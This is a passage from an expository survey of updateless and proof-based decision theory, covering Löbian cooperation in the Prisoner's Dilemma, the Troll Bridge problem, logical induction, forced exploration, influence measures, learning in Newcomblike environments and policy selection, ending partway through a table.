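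Soares and Fallenstein place a proof-searching agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an identical program. A player gets 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, and 0 for cooperating against a defector. The agent finds no proof that either action yields 3, since the players always act alike. It then finds a proof that cooperating yields 2, and cooperates.

The method is reliable only when the agent reasons about itself. Soares and Fallenstein use it to find the best action for a simple program that always chooses "Low", where "Low", "Med" and "High" yield 1, 2 and 3. PA proves that this program never chooses "Med", so it also proves that if the program chose "Med", it would get 3. If the method checks "Med" before "High", it names "Med" as the best action. A proof-searching agent's own choice is safe from such mistakes because a proof that the agent won't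 take an action would give it a reason to take that action, whereas the simple program ignores such proofs.

### Updateless choice in provability logic

Agents of this kind can run on a real computer if the problem is simple enough to state in provability logic, whose statements are built from □ and words such as "and", "or" and "not". A program can work out whether any such statement without free variables is true. Because □ is a modal operator, researchers call the best-first agent in this logic modal UDT. Slepnev devised a version of it, and Benja Fallenstein developed the theory around 2015.

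Fallenstein and Nate Soares also wrote a program that calculates what modal UDT does in a given problem. They tried it on a Newcomb problem in which the predictor fills the opaque box only if PA proves that the agent will take one box. They had already worked out an answer on a whiteboard, but the program gave a different one, in which modal UDT took whatever action its programmer had set as the default. They checked their proof and found a mistake in it.

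Modal UDT does better when a problem is provably fair, meaning that provability logic can prove that any two agents who take the same action get the same outcome. Fallenstein showed that for every such problem, adding some true axiom to PA lets modal UDT get the best outcome available to any agent. The axiom can list the outcome of each action. Modal UDT can then prove that the best action leads to the best outcome. It finds no proof of a better outcome, because adding a true axiom keeps PA sound.

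Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff found that a more general axiom, which doesn't contain the answer, is enough. The programmer can add the statement that PA is consistent, then the statement that this stronger system is consistent, and so on. For every provably fair problem, modal UDT does as well as possible if the programmer repeats this enough times.

The number of repetitions needed depends on the problem, and no single decision theory does best on every fair problem. For any theory T, someone can set a problem that calculates what T would do in it, then gives the second prize to agents who do the same and the first prize to agents who do anything else. The problem is fair because the prize depends only on the agent's action, but T always gets the second prize. This is a defect in T if one compares T with the agents who do better, but not if one compares T's action with its alternatives,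 because T would have received the second prize whichever action it took.

The provable fairness requirement matters more for UDT because it excludes many predictors. A predictor that runs the agent's program meets it, as in Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem, but one that searches for proofs about the agent may not. Patrick LaVictoire and Herreshoff found two problems that show this. One pays out if PA proves that the agent takes action a, and the other pays out if PA proves that it doesn't. An agent that always takes action a wins the first, and an agent that never does wins the second, but no modal agent wins both.

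Such an agent would have to act differently in the two problems, and PA would have to prove that it did. But the agent's behaviour depends only on what PA proves. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so the agent would find the same proofs in both problems and act the same way. A proof that it acts differently would therefore also prove that PA is consistent, which PA can't do.

### Cooperation by proof

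Löb's theorem can help two programs cooperate when they search for proofs about each other. The payoffs are the same as in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, with $1,000,000 to each program for mutual cooperation and $1,000 for mutual defection. This time the two programs may differ, and each can read the other's code before it moves. A program that cooperated only with exact copies of itself would defect against one that differed by a single irrelevant line.

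Mihaly Barasz and colleagues studied a more flexible program, FairBot, in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. To see why, let M be the statement "both cooperate". If PA proves M, each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and M is true. PA can formalize this argument, so it proves □M → M, and by Löb's theorem it proves M. Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate. Different programmers can write the two FairBots in different languages, as long as PA can prove how each behaves.

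A proof that makes itself true costs the agent $5 in the five-and-ten problem, but here it earns each program $999,000 more than mutual defection would. If PA is sound, FairBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it, because it cooperates only after proving that the other program will too.

FairBot passes up some money because it also cooperates with programs that cooperate with everyone. A second program, PrudentBot, avoids this by cooperating only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. For this additional proof, it uses PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. FairBot meets this condition, so the two cooperate. A program that cooperates with everyone fails it, so PrudentBot defects and collects the lone defector's $1,001,000.

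This kind of cooperation requires the players to agree on what they are trying to prove. In the symmetric game, mutual cooperation is the obvious candidate. If the players' payoffs differ, several outcomes might be better for both than mutual defection, and each player would prefer a different one. A comment under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* describes games with unequal payoffs as very difficult, with "no foothold at all."

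### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule causes problems of its own, as Demski explains in *Troll Bridge* (2019), which presents results by Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll. Crossing safely is worth 10 and staying put is worth 0. If the agent crosses when PA is inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. The simplest version of the agent takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove. Let C be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

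1. Suppose that PA proves C, and that the agent crosses anyway.
2. The agent would cross only if PA had also proved that crossing yields 0 or 10.
3. PA would then have proved two incompatible payoffs for an action that the agent takes, so PA would be inconsistent.
4. The troll would therefore blow up the bridge, and the agent would get −10.
5. So if PA proves C, then C is true. PA can follow this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves C.

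The agent also proves that staying put yields 0, so it doesn't cross. Demski doesn't object to this choice, because an agent that acts only on proofs can't show that PA is consistent and so can't show that the bridge is safe. But the agent is certain that the bridge would blow up if it crossed, when it should be unsure. It reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

In the version with probabilities, the choice itself is wrong. The agent assigns probability zero to anything it can disprove. It crosses if it assigns crossing probability zero, which is a form of the chicken rule, and otherwise takes the action with the higher expected utility. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing yields −10. Crossing then has the lower expected utility, so the agent could cross only because of the chicken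 rule, and the troll would blow up the bridge. The agent can therefore prove that if crossing provably yields −10, then it does yield −10. By Löb's theorem, it proves that crossing yields −10, so it doesn't cross.

An agent that thought there was a 1% chance of the bridge blowing up would value crossing at 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−10) = 9.8. Demski's agent is instead certain that crossing would blow up the bridge, so it would refuse to cross even if the payoff from an explosion were −0.000001 rather than −10.

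The chicken rule stops PA from proving that the agent won't cross, so crossing remains consistent with PA. But if the agent in fact stays put, the only imagined cases consistent with PA in which it crosses are those where PA proves that it won't, and the chicken rule therefore makes it cross. The troll blows up the bridge in exactly those cases. Demski calls this a catch-22, because the agent needs the chicken rule to avoid spurious proofs, but the rule leads to another bad proof.

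Eisenstat first devised the problem as an objection to a different repair, Scott Garrabrant's conjecture that proof length could separate genuine consequences from spurious ones. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a purely mathematical version, in which one action yields 5 and the other yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. An agent that chooses the second action only if it can prove that this action yields 10 will choose the first and get 5.

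Occasional random crossings don't help either if the troll also blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses at random. According to *Troll Bridge*, even an agent that learns from experience which mathematical claims to believe may cross safely for a long time, find the Löb proof one day, and never cross again. An agent that learns only from rewards and doesn't reason about proofs can avoid this. If it starts out confident enough that crossing is good, it keeps crossing.

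Some readers thought the agent was right. One restated its reasoning: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so I must have proved my own consistency, so I am inconsistent and the bridge will blow up. Demski replied that a chess player considering a move shouldn't reason that only a mad player would make it and that a mad player would go on to lose. The player has to work out where the move leads before deciding whether it is mad. The reader then asked for a chess position in which an agent would make this mistake. Demski didn't offer one and doesn't claim that such cases are common, but uses the bridge example to test theories of counterfactuals.

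Another objection is that the proof depends on details of the agent's code, such as what it does when two actions tie. Demski answers that the troll can change its own rule to match. A third reader distrusts any proof that uses the inconsistency of PA as a step. Demski replies that a logic without such proofs would have to be very unusual, and might also lose ordinary inferences, such as the one from a statement to its double negation.

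Demski allows that Troll Bridge may be too hard and that agents may have to remain vulnerable to it. The alternative is to give up the chicken rule, but that would bring back the five-and-ten problem, which Demski considers much more common. An agent without the rule would need another way to reject spurious proofs, which Demski suggests might require a full theory of logical counterfactuals.

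## How can an agent estimate influence it cannot prove?

An agent that can prove nothing about a predictor may still have evidence about it, such as the predictor's track record or part of its code. The agent can use this evidence to estimate its influence, which is how much the probability of an event differs between its available choices, whatever the source of the difference. In the counterfactual mugging, the relevant event is the predictor forecasting that the agent will pay.

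### What a discovered influence is worth

Let d be the amount by which a policy of paying raises the probability of that forecast. At Nesov's stakes, an updateless agent pays if it believes that d exceeds only 0.01. With stakes of $10 and $100, a policy of paying beats refusing by 0.5 × 100d − 0.5 × 10 = 50d − 5, so the agent pays if it believes that d exceeds 0.1.

Suppose the agent at first believes the predictor guesses at random. Then d is 0, and a policy of paying loses $5 on average. The coin lands heads. Before deciding whether to pay, the agent studies the predictor's code and now thinks there is a 20% chance that it is always right. This raises d to 0.2, and the policy of paying now gains $5 on average, so the agent pays. This assumes that the agent may act on its latest estimate of d instead of its first. An updateful agent could read the same code and arrive at the same d, but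 it would refuse to pay even if d were 1. After seeing heads, it no longer considers the tails world, which is the only one where d affects its money.

### Actions the agent rarely takes

The obvious way to estimate d is to condition on each action and compare the results. An agent that is certain of its choice can't do this. An agent with a little uncertainty can, but its estimate may depend on strange cases. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an agent that will take its best action only if cosmic rays hit it. If the agent learned it had taken this action, it would conclude that it was damaged and pay to have itself reset.

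Suppose the best action yields $10, the alternative yields $5, and a reset costs $20. Conditional on taking the $10, the agent expects to lose $10 overall, so it takes the $5. The damage explains why this agent would take the $10, but it doesn't affect what would happen if the agent chose to.

An agent that misjudges an action may keep avoiding it and so never get the feedback that would correct the mistake. Demski and Garrabrant warn that spurious counterfactuals can persist in this way.

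### Logical induction

To estimate its influence on a predictor, an agent needs probabilities for claims about what programs do. It can't keep these fully coherent, because a coherent reasoner is certain of everything basic arithmetic entails.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a weaker standard that a reasoner with limited time can meet. It treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents represents a probability of 0.5. Traders, which are programs, buy and sell shares at these prices while a slow process proves theorems one by one. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

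Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets this standard. Each day it combines a growing number of traders into one and looks for prices at which the combined trader has no wish to trade. They prove that the resulting probabilities have several useful properties:

- They become logically consistent in the limit.
- They follow patterns in mathematics, often long before anyone could prove the individual cases.
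- Where there is no efficient way to find a pattern, they match the observed frequencies. For large n, the inductor gives about a 10% chance to the nth digit of π being a 7.
- They become accurate about the inductor's own current probabilities, without falling into paradoxes of self-reference.

These properties suit an agent that faces predictors. Suppose the agent meets a new predictor every day, and each forecast provably matches the agent's choice, though the proofs take years to find. If the inductor kept pricing "today's forecast matches my choice" at 60 cents, a trader could buy a share every day and profit without limit. The price must therefore approach $1, and a given day's share can be priced near $1 before that day's proof is found.

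The guarantees concern the long run, with no useful bound on how long the inductor takes to meet them. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm theoretically interesting but impractical, because it uses its resources inefficiently and doesn't select which questions to work on. They also leave unclear how well an inductor answers questions about mathematically false suppositions, which include any supposition that the agent takes an action it doesn't take.

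In a repeated version of the five-and-ten problem, an agent chooses between $5 and $10 every day, using a logical inductor's probabilities conditional on each choice. Traders bet on these conditional probabilities, and the market cancels a bet if its condition turns out false. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money and bets that the agent will get nothing if it takes the $10. The agent relies on the resulting price and takes the $5. This cancels the bet, so the trader loses nothing and can make the same bet the next day. Some logical inductors would therefore lead the agent to take the $5 forever.

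A programmer could prevent this by giving the early money to other traders, but would have to know which ones to fund. Another fix is to assign probability 1 to everything already proved. That solves this example, since there is a short proof that taking the $10 yields $10, but the agent needs the inductor for influences it can't prove.

### Forced exploration

The agent can get evidence about an action by sometimes taking it. Suppose it takes any action that it gives less than a 1% chance. This rule is a probabilistic relative of the chicken rule. The agent will now take the $10 on some days, and the rich trader will lose its bets on those days. In the long run, the agent will take the $5 on at most 1% of days. Merely believing that it had a 1% chance of taking the $10 wouldn't be enough, since the trader loses money only when the agent actually takes it.

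Exploration is dangerous if one of the options is a disaster. The agent can explore less often as time passes, but the probability must not fall too quickly. If it explores with probability 1/2ⁿ on day n, it will explore only once on average, even if it runs forever. With probability 1/n, it keeps exploring forever, but on a shrinking share of days.

A predictor creates a further difficulty, because exploring may not have the same effects as choosing. Suppose the agent receives the $5 or $10 it takes, plus $100 multiplied by the probability its own inductor had given to its taking the $5. The inductor doesn't know on which days the agent will explore. With exploration on 1% of days, the rewards are:

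| What the agent usually takes | Reward on a day it takes the $5 | Reward on a day it takes the $10 |
|---|---|---|
| the $5 | $5 + $99 = $104 | $10 + $99 = $109 |
| the $10 | $5 + $1 = $6 | $10 + $1 = $11 |

Whichever option it usually takes, the agent finds that it gets $5 more on days when it takes the $10. So it settles on the $10 and earns about $11 a day, when it could have earned about $104. This is Newcomb's problem with a predictor that knows exactly what the agent knows about itself. On exploratory days, the agent learns what happens when it departs from the forecast, but its real choice is what the forecast will be.

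The same thing can happen in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent that tries to imitate the agent. An agent that starts out cooperating and defects at random finds that defecting gives it a higher payoff, because the opponent didn't predict it. The agent learns to defect more often, and the opponent learns to expect this.

If the predictor could foresee each exploratory step, its forecast would be certain and correct every day. Taking the $5 would then bring $105 and taking the $10 would bring only $10, so the evidence would favor taking the $5 instead. Exploration therefore reveals the agent's influence only if the predictor foresees the exploration, and whether it does is part of what the agent is trying to find out.

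A predictor that reads probabilities can also defeat any attempt to improve them. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) gives an example with n closed boxes, in which Emma estimates how likely Dan is to choose each box. Omega knows her estimates and fills the boxes so that the best choice is the first box to which she gives a probability of 1/n or less. Such a box always exists because the probabilities add up to 1. Emma is then at least 1 − 1/n sure that Dan will not choose the best box, or at least 90% sure if there are ten boxes. The paper concludes that no entity can guarantee a choice that is best in this sense. An agent forecasting its own choice would be in the same position as Emma.

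### Influence measures

A predictor may reward exactly one policy, so no estimation method can succeed in every possible world. In the post series *UDT1.01*, the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor (2024) therefore asks which kinds of world an updateless agent could hope to learn about.

In general, the probability of each observation may depend on the agent's entire policy. With two actions, two observations and ten steps, a full description of such a world takes more than 10³¹¹ numbers by Diffractor's rough formula. UDT 1.1 assumes that the agent's prior already contains this information. Diffractor objects that this assumption hides the hardest part of the problem, which is how the agent could come to know so much.

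Diffractor proposes a restriction called local affineness, which requires the probability of each next observation to be a constant plus a weighted sum of the agent's action probabilities. Changing what the agent does in one situation then has a fixed effect on what it observes in another, regardless of its policy elsewhere. This restriction shrinks the description of the ten-step world to about four million numbers.

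Under this assumption, the agent can quantify its influence. Suppose there are two actions and two observations, each labelled 0 and 1. The signed influence of situation s on situation t is the change in the probability of observing 1 after t when the agent switches from action 0 to action 1 in s. Its sign gives the direction of the effect, and its absolute value gives the strength. For example, an influence of 0.03 means that the switch raises the probability by three percentage points.

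In the second version of the coin of unknown bias, for example, the payout depends on the agent's overall chance of paying. The agent's choice after seeing a set of trial results with prior probability q has an influence of q on the payout, whatever the agent does after other results. These influences add up to 1 across all possible sets of results.

Under strict local affineness, the total influence on any one observation is at most 1. If 50 situations each had an influence of 0.03 on the same observation, the agent could choose its actions so that every effect pushed in the same direction, and the probability would have to move by 1.5, which is impossible. This limit excludes worlds in which a tyrannical predictor makes every action matter greatly to the same early event, so that an updateless agent spends its whole existence trying to satisfy that predictor.

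Diffractor also uses influence as a rough guide to which effects of an action matter most. If the prior probability of the agent's present situation exceeds the size of its influence on the first observation, the ordinary consequences of its action tend to matter more. Otherwise, its effect on that first observation tends to matter more. The guide doesn't account for the stakes. For a hitchhiker who expects to pay the 99% accurate driver, reaching the city has a probability of 0.99 and paying has an influence of 0.98 on the rescue. By this guide, the $1,000 matters slightly more than the rescue, although the rescue is worth a thousand times as much. Diffractor offers the guide only as an approximation. The full calculation adds up the effects on every situation, weighted by probability and value.

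### Effects on the future, the past and other branches

UDT1.01 divides the effects of an action into those on the agent's future, those on its past, and those on branches that it is not in. The effects on the past and on other branches run through predictions, so neither requires a signal that travels backwards in time. With one fixed prior, the earlier examples divide as follows, taking a dollar as one unit of utility:

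| Choice | Effect on the future | Effect on the past | Effect on other branches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing the greenhouse roof on a low reading | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Paying a 99% accurate driver | 0.99 × (−1,000) = −990 | 0.98 × 1,000,000 = 980,000 | 0 | 979,010 |
| Paying a perfect mugger | 0.5 × (−10) = −5 | 0 | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 45 |

UDT1.01 has a fourth term, which corrects for cases where the agent's earlier self expects its later self to misjudge the consequences of an action. For example, the later self may overlook effects that early commitments can themselves have.

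An effect on the past can also be a reason not to pay. In one of Diffractor's examples, a house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cost $10,000 to remove. A perfect predictor sends the owner a letter only if either the house has termites or the owner will respond by sending $100, but not both. An EDT agent that receives the letter pays, because paying would be evidence that there are no termites. But its choice influences only whether the letter arrives, not whether the house has termites. The letter has a 99% chance of arriving if the agent's policy is to pay and a 1% chance if it is to refuse. Under the prior, paying costs $199 on average and refusing costs $100, so an updateless agent refuses.

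Local affineness applies to the probabilities of observations, and doesn't ensure that expected utility is also linear. Diffractor illustrates this with a game in which the agent can accept a safe 0.5 units of utility or fight a monster. It gets 1 for catching the monster unprepared and 0 for finding it prepared, and the monster is prepared with the same probability, p, that the agent fights. The expected utility is

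0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p²

Always fighting yields 0 and never fighting yields 0.5. The best policy is to fight a quarter of the time, which yields 0.5625. UDT 1.0 can miss this policy because the value of fighting here depends on how likely the agent is to fight.

Diffractor proposes that the agent estimate its current policy and ask whether it would do better to take an action slightly more often. In the monster game, fighting more often helps if p, the agent's estimated probability of fighting, is below 1/4 and hurts if it is above. The agent then takes whichever action it would do better to take more often, without randomizing. If it always fought, a good logical inductor would predict this, p would rise above 1/4, and the agent would stop fighting. The estimate should therefore settle near 1/4, with the agent fighting about a quarter of the time and unable to predict when.

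Small improvements can still lead to a poor policy. In the red and green button problem, an agent that first expects to press red moves towards the $5 outcome, as a UDT 1.0 agent does. Diffractor concedes that the method may miss the best policy but hopes that it will rarely get stuck when the agent can adjust its policy in very many situations.

The agent also doesn't have to work out which situations each action influences. It could learn from experience that keeping secrets tends to benefit it, without identifying every situation in which somebody's trust depends on this. If it tracks only each action's effect on expected utility, it needs about two thousand numbers for the ten-step world. That count still grows exponentially with the number of steps, and Diffractor knows of no principled way to reduce it further by grouping similar situations. Diffractor promises an algorithm in the eighth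 of ten posts, but the contents page lists only five.

### Learning when rewards depend on the policy

Reinforcement learning is a more practical way to estimate the value of actions. The agent tries them and comes to favour those that have brought high rewards. The standard theory assumes that the reward depends on the agent's situation and action, but not on its policy. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens without this assumption.

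For example, an experimenter might have a self-driving car drive carefully on some days and aggressively on others, chosen at random so that other drivers can't tell which to expect. The results might show that careful driving prevents enough accidents to justify the longer journeys. But once drivers know that cars of this type are always careful, they may cut in front of them, which makes journeys much longer and removes some of the safety benefit. Because the experiment kept drivers from anticipating careful driving, it didn't measure the effects of a careful policy, which the manufacturer needed to know.

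Bell and colleagues study value-based agents, which keep an estimate of the reward for each action in each situation and increasingly take whichever action has the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability p with which the agent takes one box, but not how its randomisation will turn out. One box pays 10 if the predictor expects one-boxing and 0 otherwise, while both boxes pay 15 or 5. The average rewards are:

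One box: 10p

Both boxes: 10p + 5

The whole policy: p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

The best policy is to always take one box, which earns 10. But for every value of p, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one, so the agent learns to take both and earns 5.

Their first theorem generalises this. A policy is strongly ratifiable if every action it uses is among the best available, given that the agent follows that policy. Suppose an agent increasingly takes the action with the highest estimate, and its estimates become accurate if its policy settles. Bell and colleagues prove that the agent can then settle only on a policy that is strongly ratifiable in the situations it keeps encountering. In their Newcomb problem, the only such policy is to take both boxes, so an agent that keeps exploring can't settle on the best policy there.

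An agent that stops exploring can settle on a wider range of policies, because it may never learn that the actions it has abandoned look better. Its estimates only need to be accurate for the actions it keeps taking, and those actions must all do equally well under its final policy. Any deterministic policy meets this condition, including one-boxing, but so do many bad policies.

The result also depends on what the predictor can see. Bell and colleagues note that if it predicts the action itself with a fixed accuracy, even when the agent randomises, the problem becomes an ordinary one for reinforcement learning. The agent then usually finds a full box when it tries one-boxing.

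When rewards vary smoothly with the policy, at least one strongly ratifiable policy always exists, but it needn't be good. In a game against an opponent that uses the agent's own policy, the ratifiable policies are those that form a Nash equilibrium with themselves. If each player gets 2 when both choose A, 1 when both choose B, and nothing when their choices differ, always choosing B is ratifiable although it earns half as much as always choosing A, the same problem as in the example of the red and green buttons.

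Some agents never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, a man must stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death has already gone to the city where it predicts he will be. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city half the time. An agent that always takes the action with the higher estimate, apart from occasional exploration, never mixes its choices evenly, so it can't settle. A softmax agent, which chooses actions with probabilities that rise smoothly with their estimates, can do better. In experiments on a version where Aleppo is less dangerous, softmax agents reliably learned the best policy, choosing Aleppo two-thirds of the time, as long as they became less random slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues constructed a three-action problem in which such agents almost surely never settle, because each step of learning tends to push them away from the only ratifiable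 policy.

If an agent switches between actions forever, the share of time it spends on each may still settle. For problems with a single situation, and agents whose randomness fades away, Bell and colleagues prove that all actions with a lasting share must yield equal rewards when the agent takes them consistently. If there is more than one such action, then for each of them some other action must look at least as good while the agent is taking it, or the agent would never leave it. An action that is excellent as a policy can still end up with no share because it looks bad when the agent explores it. For example, one-boxing yields a reward of 10 as a policy but 0 when explored by an agent that normally takes both boxes. The shares may also never settle. In a form of rock-paper-scissors where a loss subtracts ten times as much reward as a win adds, simulated agents cycled among the moves in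 longer and longer periods, though Bell and colleagues couldn't prove that this continues forever.

### Assigning values to whole policies

These failures arise because the agent chooses a policy but learns the values of single actions. It could instead learn the value of each policy, as UDT 1.1 would suggest. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents that do this learn to choose the best of the policies they consider, but leave open how practical this approach would be.

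Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built a small agent that evaluates whole policies (*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, 2026). Infra-Bayesianism is a theory for agents whose hypotheses don't include an exact description of the world. The agent can keep a set of hypotheses without assigning probabilities to them, and it picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected value across the set. When an observation rules out a branch, the agent adds that branch's value to a running total instead of discarding it. In the counterfactual mugging, an agent that has seen heads would carry forward 50 for a policy of paying and 0 for refusing, so it would still prefer to pay.

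Aryal and colleagues tested their agent on a Newcomb problem with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. If the predictor's accuracy is α, always taking one box is worth 10α and always taking both is worth 1 + 10(1 − α). One-boxing is better when α exceeds 0.55, that is, when the agent's choice changes the probability of a full box by more than 0.1. The 0.1 threshold is the same as in the $10 and $100 mugging because the possible gain is again ten times the cost. In simulations, the agent took one box above the threshold and both boxes below it.

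The agent didn't have to discover its influence, however, because the programmers gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. In a separate experiment, the agent did learn by playing two slot machines, one of which might be a trap. When 99% of worlds contained a trap but an ordinary Bayesian agent initially believed that only 1% did, its catastrophe rate was 65%, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. When traps were rare and the Bayesian agent knew it, the infra-Bayesian agent did worse because of its caution. Its median shortfall from the best possible reward was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for the Bayesian agent. Rewards in this experiment depended only on which machine the agent played, so the experiment didn't test whether the agent could learn how its policy affects a predictor.

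## Should an agent also disregard what it learns by thinking?

An updateless agent sets its observations aside when it compares policies, but the thinking it does to compare them also changes its beliefs. An agent that studies the mugger's code and raises its estimate of d from 0 to 0.2 pays the $10, but it would have refused if it had kept its first estimate. An agent is logically updateless if it judges policies by the probabilities it gave to mathematical claims before working out whether they were true.

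### A mathematical coin

Nesov posed the question by replacing the coin in counterfactual mugging with a digit of π. If the 10,000th decimal digit is even, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, provided it predicts that the agent would have paid on an even digit. The agent hasn't calculated the digit, so it gives each parity a probability of 0.5, and a policy of paying is worth $4,950, as it was with the coin. The agent then calculates the digit and gets 8. If it updates on this, it expects to lose $100 by paying, so it refuses. This problem arises only for a bounded agent, one with limited time and memory, because an agent with unlimited computing power would know every digit from the start.

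In *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, Slepnev argues that an agent that wants to be consistent must treat the digit as it treats the coin, even though only the coin could have turned out differently. Suppose an AI must write a program P that will face the mugger. The AI can't calculate the digit but P will be able to, and the AI receives whatever P wins or loses. All that matters about P is whether it pays when asked, so the AI is choosing whether to take a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. It takes the bet by writing a P that pays even after proving that the digit is even. If an agent should always act as it would have programmed a successor to act, it must keep its initial probabilities for mathematical claims forever. Slepnev found this startling because the digit may be as obvious to P as 2 + 2 = 4, and P would then be paying to benefit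 a world as impossible as one where 2 + 2 = 5.

A reader objected that the problem is not well defined. If the digit is odd, the predictor must work out what the agent would have done after confirming that it was even, but an agent that checks an odd digit finds that it is odd. Nesov answered that the predictor can find the test for evenness in the agent's code, overwrite its result, and run the rest. Dai replied that the outcome then depends on how the predictor makes this change, and that nobody can say what an agent would do if 1 were even. The difficulty disappears if the predictor chooses the position of the digit at random, since it can then test the agent on another position where the digit really is even, or if the agent can't do the calculation and has to take the predictor's word. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) holds that an agent that can't do the calculation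 should agree to pay.

### Beliefs held before any thinking

A fair coin has a natural starting probability, but an agent that hasn't yet thought about mathematics has little reason to prefer one probability to another, and some of its first guesses will be absurd. At Nesov's stakes, a policy of paying is worthwhile if the probability of the favourable case is above 1/101. Suppose an agent's first guess gave a 1% chance to 2 + 2 = 5. It would pay $100 to a predictor that promised $10,000 if the sum were 5, since its expected gain would be 0.01 × $10,000 − 0.99 × $100 = $1, and it would keep paying after it learned that the sum is 4.

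Wyeth (2025), in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, takes this as a reason to doubt the whole approach. Agents that update can start from different priors without much harm, because reasonable priors tend to lead to similar beliefs given enough evidence. An updateless agent keeps using its original prior, so evidence never corrects a mistake in it. Wyeth also found that updateless decision theorists disagree about how early that prior should be set. On the strictest view, it should be set before the agent exists, because other agents may have reasoned about its code when deciding whether to build it. The agent would then have to choose its commitments using only what it could know about the universe by pure reason. If it also kept its first beliefs about mathematics, one early error could leave it with a foolish strategy forever. Wyeth would not build a robot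 that way, but accepts that somebody might find a prior that makes nearly every commitment look bad until the agent is clever enough to judge it.

Both pressures appear in Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*. One machine values only paperclips and another values only staples. Whether a distant digit is odd or even decides which of them controls the universe, and the one in control can make either 10¹⁰ of the thing it wants or 10²⁰ of the thing the other wants. Before calculating the digit, each machine would welcome a deal to hand over control, because it replaces a half chance of 10¹⁰ with a half chance of 10²⁰. After the calculation, the machine in control gets nothing from the deal. Dai then considers three options for people with different values who are building an AI together, without choosing among them. They could agree now on how much weight each person's values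 get, but the agreement would probably look wrong once they knew the relevant mathematics. They could let the AI set the weights later, when it knows more, or they could bargain as if they knew even less than they do.

### Agent simulates predictor

The philosopher Gary Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem in which extra computing power makes an agent poorer. The predictor is too weak to simulate the agent, but it knows the agent's decision theory and computing power. The agent can fully simulate the predictor.

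1. The agent runs the simulation and learns whether the opaque box is full.
2. It now gives one of the two predictions a probability of 1, and that probability stays the same whichever action it supposes it will take.
3. Taking both boxes therefore looks better by $1,000, so it takes both.
4. The predictor can follow this reasoning without running the agent, so it leaves the opaque box empty.

The agent leaves with $1,000. An agent that didn't run the simulation, and that the predictor could foresee taking one box, would have left with $1,000,000, so the simulation costs the agent $999,000. Unlike a CDT agent, it would treat the prediction as depending on its choice, but it has already worked out the prediction by the time it chooses, so it treats the prediction as fixed.

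Slepnev formalized the problem using proof searches. The predictor uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which prove more than PA does, but it checks only proofs up to a fixed length. The agent uses PA and can search far enough to retrace every step the predictor takes. If the box is full, the agent proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000. If the box is empty, it proves that taking both yields $1,000 and finds no proof of anything better. It therefore takes both in either case. This has a short proof in ZFC, so the predictor leaves the box empty. If the agent and predictor swap axioms and search limits, the agent can no longer retrace the predictor's work. It can still prove that the box is full exactly when it takes one box, so it takes one and gets $1,000,000.

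In the version where the agent loses, it ends up with less money because it looked. One could argue that it is still right to take both boxes, since PA can't prove that ZFC is consistent and the agent therefore has no reason to trust the predictor. But readers of the problem noticed that the agent could prove that any agent who relies on a long proof gets only $1,000. Running the simulation does no harm if the agent then ignores the result, but the formal agents of the time had no way to ignore what they had learned.

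### Policy selection

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) gives the agent a way to do this. The agent reasons with a logical inductor, whose probabilities improve the longer it runs. Let n be the number of steps the inductor can run before the agent must act, and f(n) a much smaller number, such as the logarithm of n.

1. The agent runs the inductor for f(n) steps.
2. With the probabilities it has at that point, it picks the best policy from a list. A policy here is a program that will receive the inductor's probabilities after n steps and return an action.
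3. It runs the inductor for the remaining steps, gives the result to the policy, and does what the policy returns.

The agent uses its crude early beliefs only to choose a policy for using its better later ones. The policies on the list include "take whichever action the final probabilities favour" and "take one box whatever the final probabilities are". The agent also explores by occasionally picking a policy at random.

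Suppose the agent has a million steps and the predictor has a thousand. If the agent picks its policy after 20 steps, it doesn't know what the predictor will do, but it can expect the predictor to repeat those 20 steps and see which policy they lead to. Taking one box then looks better, so the agent chooses that policy, the predictor foresees it, and the box is full. If the agent had waited until step 5,000, it could have worked out the prediction before choosing, and it would have lost the $999,000 again.

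Demski goes through a series of problems in this way. The results hold in the long run, for large n:

| Problem | What the agent does | What this requires |
|---|---|---|
| Five-and-ten | takes the $10 | occasional random choices of policy |
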